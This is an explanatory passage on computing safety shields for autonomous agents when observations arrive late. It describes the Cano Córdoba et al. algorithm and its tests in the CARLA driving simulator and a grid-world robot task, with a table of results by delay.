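When observations arrive δ steps late, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the agent's actions since then. It can use these to compute every state the system may have reached. For example, if a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step and the delay is three steps, the pedestrian may be up to 3 metres from the last observed position.

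When information is delayed, the shield needs an action that is safe in every state the system might currently be in. Suppose a robot has to step aside, and a child may be standing directly to its left or directly to its right. Neither stepping left nor stepping right is safe in both cases. The robot could avoid a collision with current information, but it can't guarantee this with delayed information. The shield must therefore keep the robot out of such situations.

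The strategy therefore has to depend on the old state and the queue of δ actions taken since. A simple way to compute it is to treat each combination of state and queue as a separate state. With three possible actions and a delay of three steps, this gives 27 queues per original state, and that number grows exponentially with the delay.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use an algorithm by Chen and colleagues that increases the delay one step at a time. It first solves the game without a delay and removes the lost states, then solves it for a delay of one step, and continues up to δ. This works because a state that is lost under a short delay is also lost under a longer one. The worst-case time is still exponential in the delay, but the algorithm is much faster in practice.

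If several replacement actions are safe, the shield can choose the one that maximizes either robustness or controllability. Robustness is the smallest number of steps in which the system could reach an unsafe state. Controllability is the longest delay under which a state is still safe. The current state is unknown, so the shield averages the chosen measure over all the states the action could lead to. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that also presents this work, describes both pre-shields and post-shields for delayed observations.

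Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested post-shields in the driving simulator CARLA, with a driver they had made more reckless. The shield had to prevent collisions with another car at a crossing in one scenario and with pedestrians in another. They also tested a robot that collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it. The table gives the time needed to compute the pedestrian shield and the robot's results with the robustness rule, averaged over 100 games of 2,000 steps.

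| Delay in steps | Time to compute the pedestrian shield, seconds | Treasures collected | Shield interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 119 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A three-step delay reduced the robot's score by 37%, because the shield had to keep the robot further from the child's last known position. The controllability rule gave similar scores but takes longer to compute for short delays.

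In CARLA, longer delays made the shield brake earlier. It sometimes switched on and off several times in one run because it prepared for dangerous behaviour by the other car that then didn't happen. The shields prevented all collisions in the tested scenarios, but the pedestrian shield occasionally reached states where it had no safe action, because its model rounded positions and speeds. The guarantee doesn't cover these states, although no violation occurred in them.

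The method counts delays in whole steps, each lasting half a second in the driving tests. A shield for a 0.6-second delay would therefore have to assume a full second. Shorter steps would mean more steps of delay and a larger game. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest using timed games to compute delay-resistant shields in continuous time. But in standard timed games the players always know the current state, so this approach would need a way to represent late observations.
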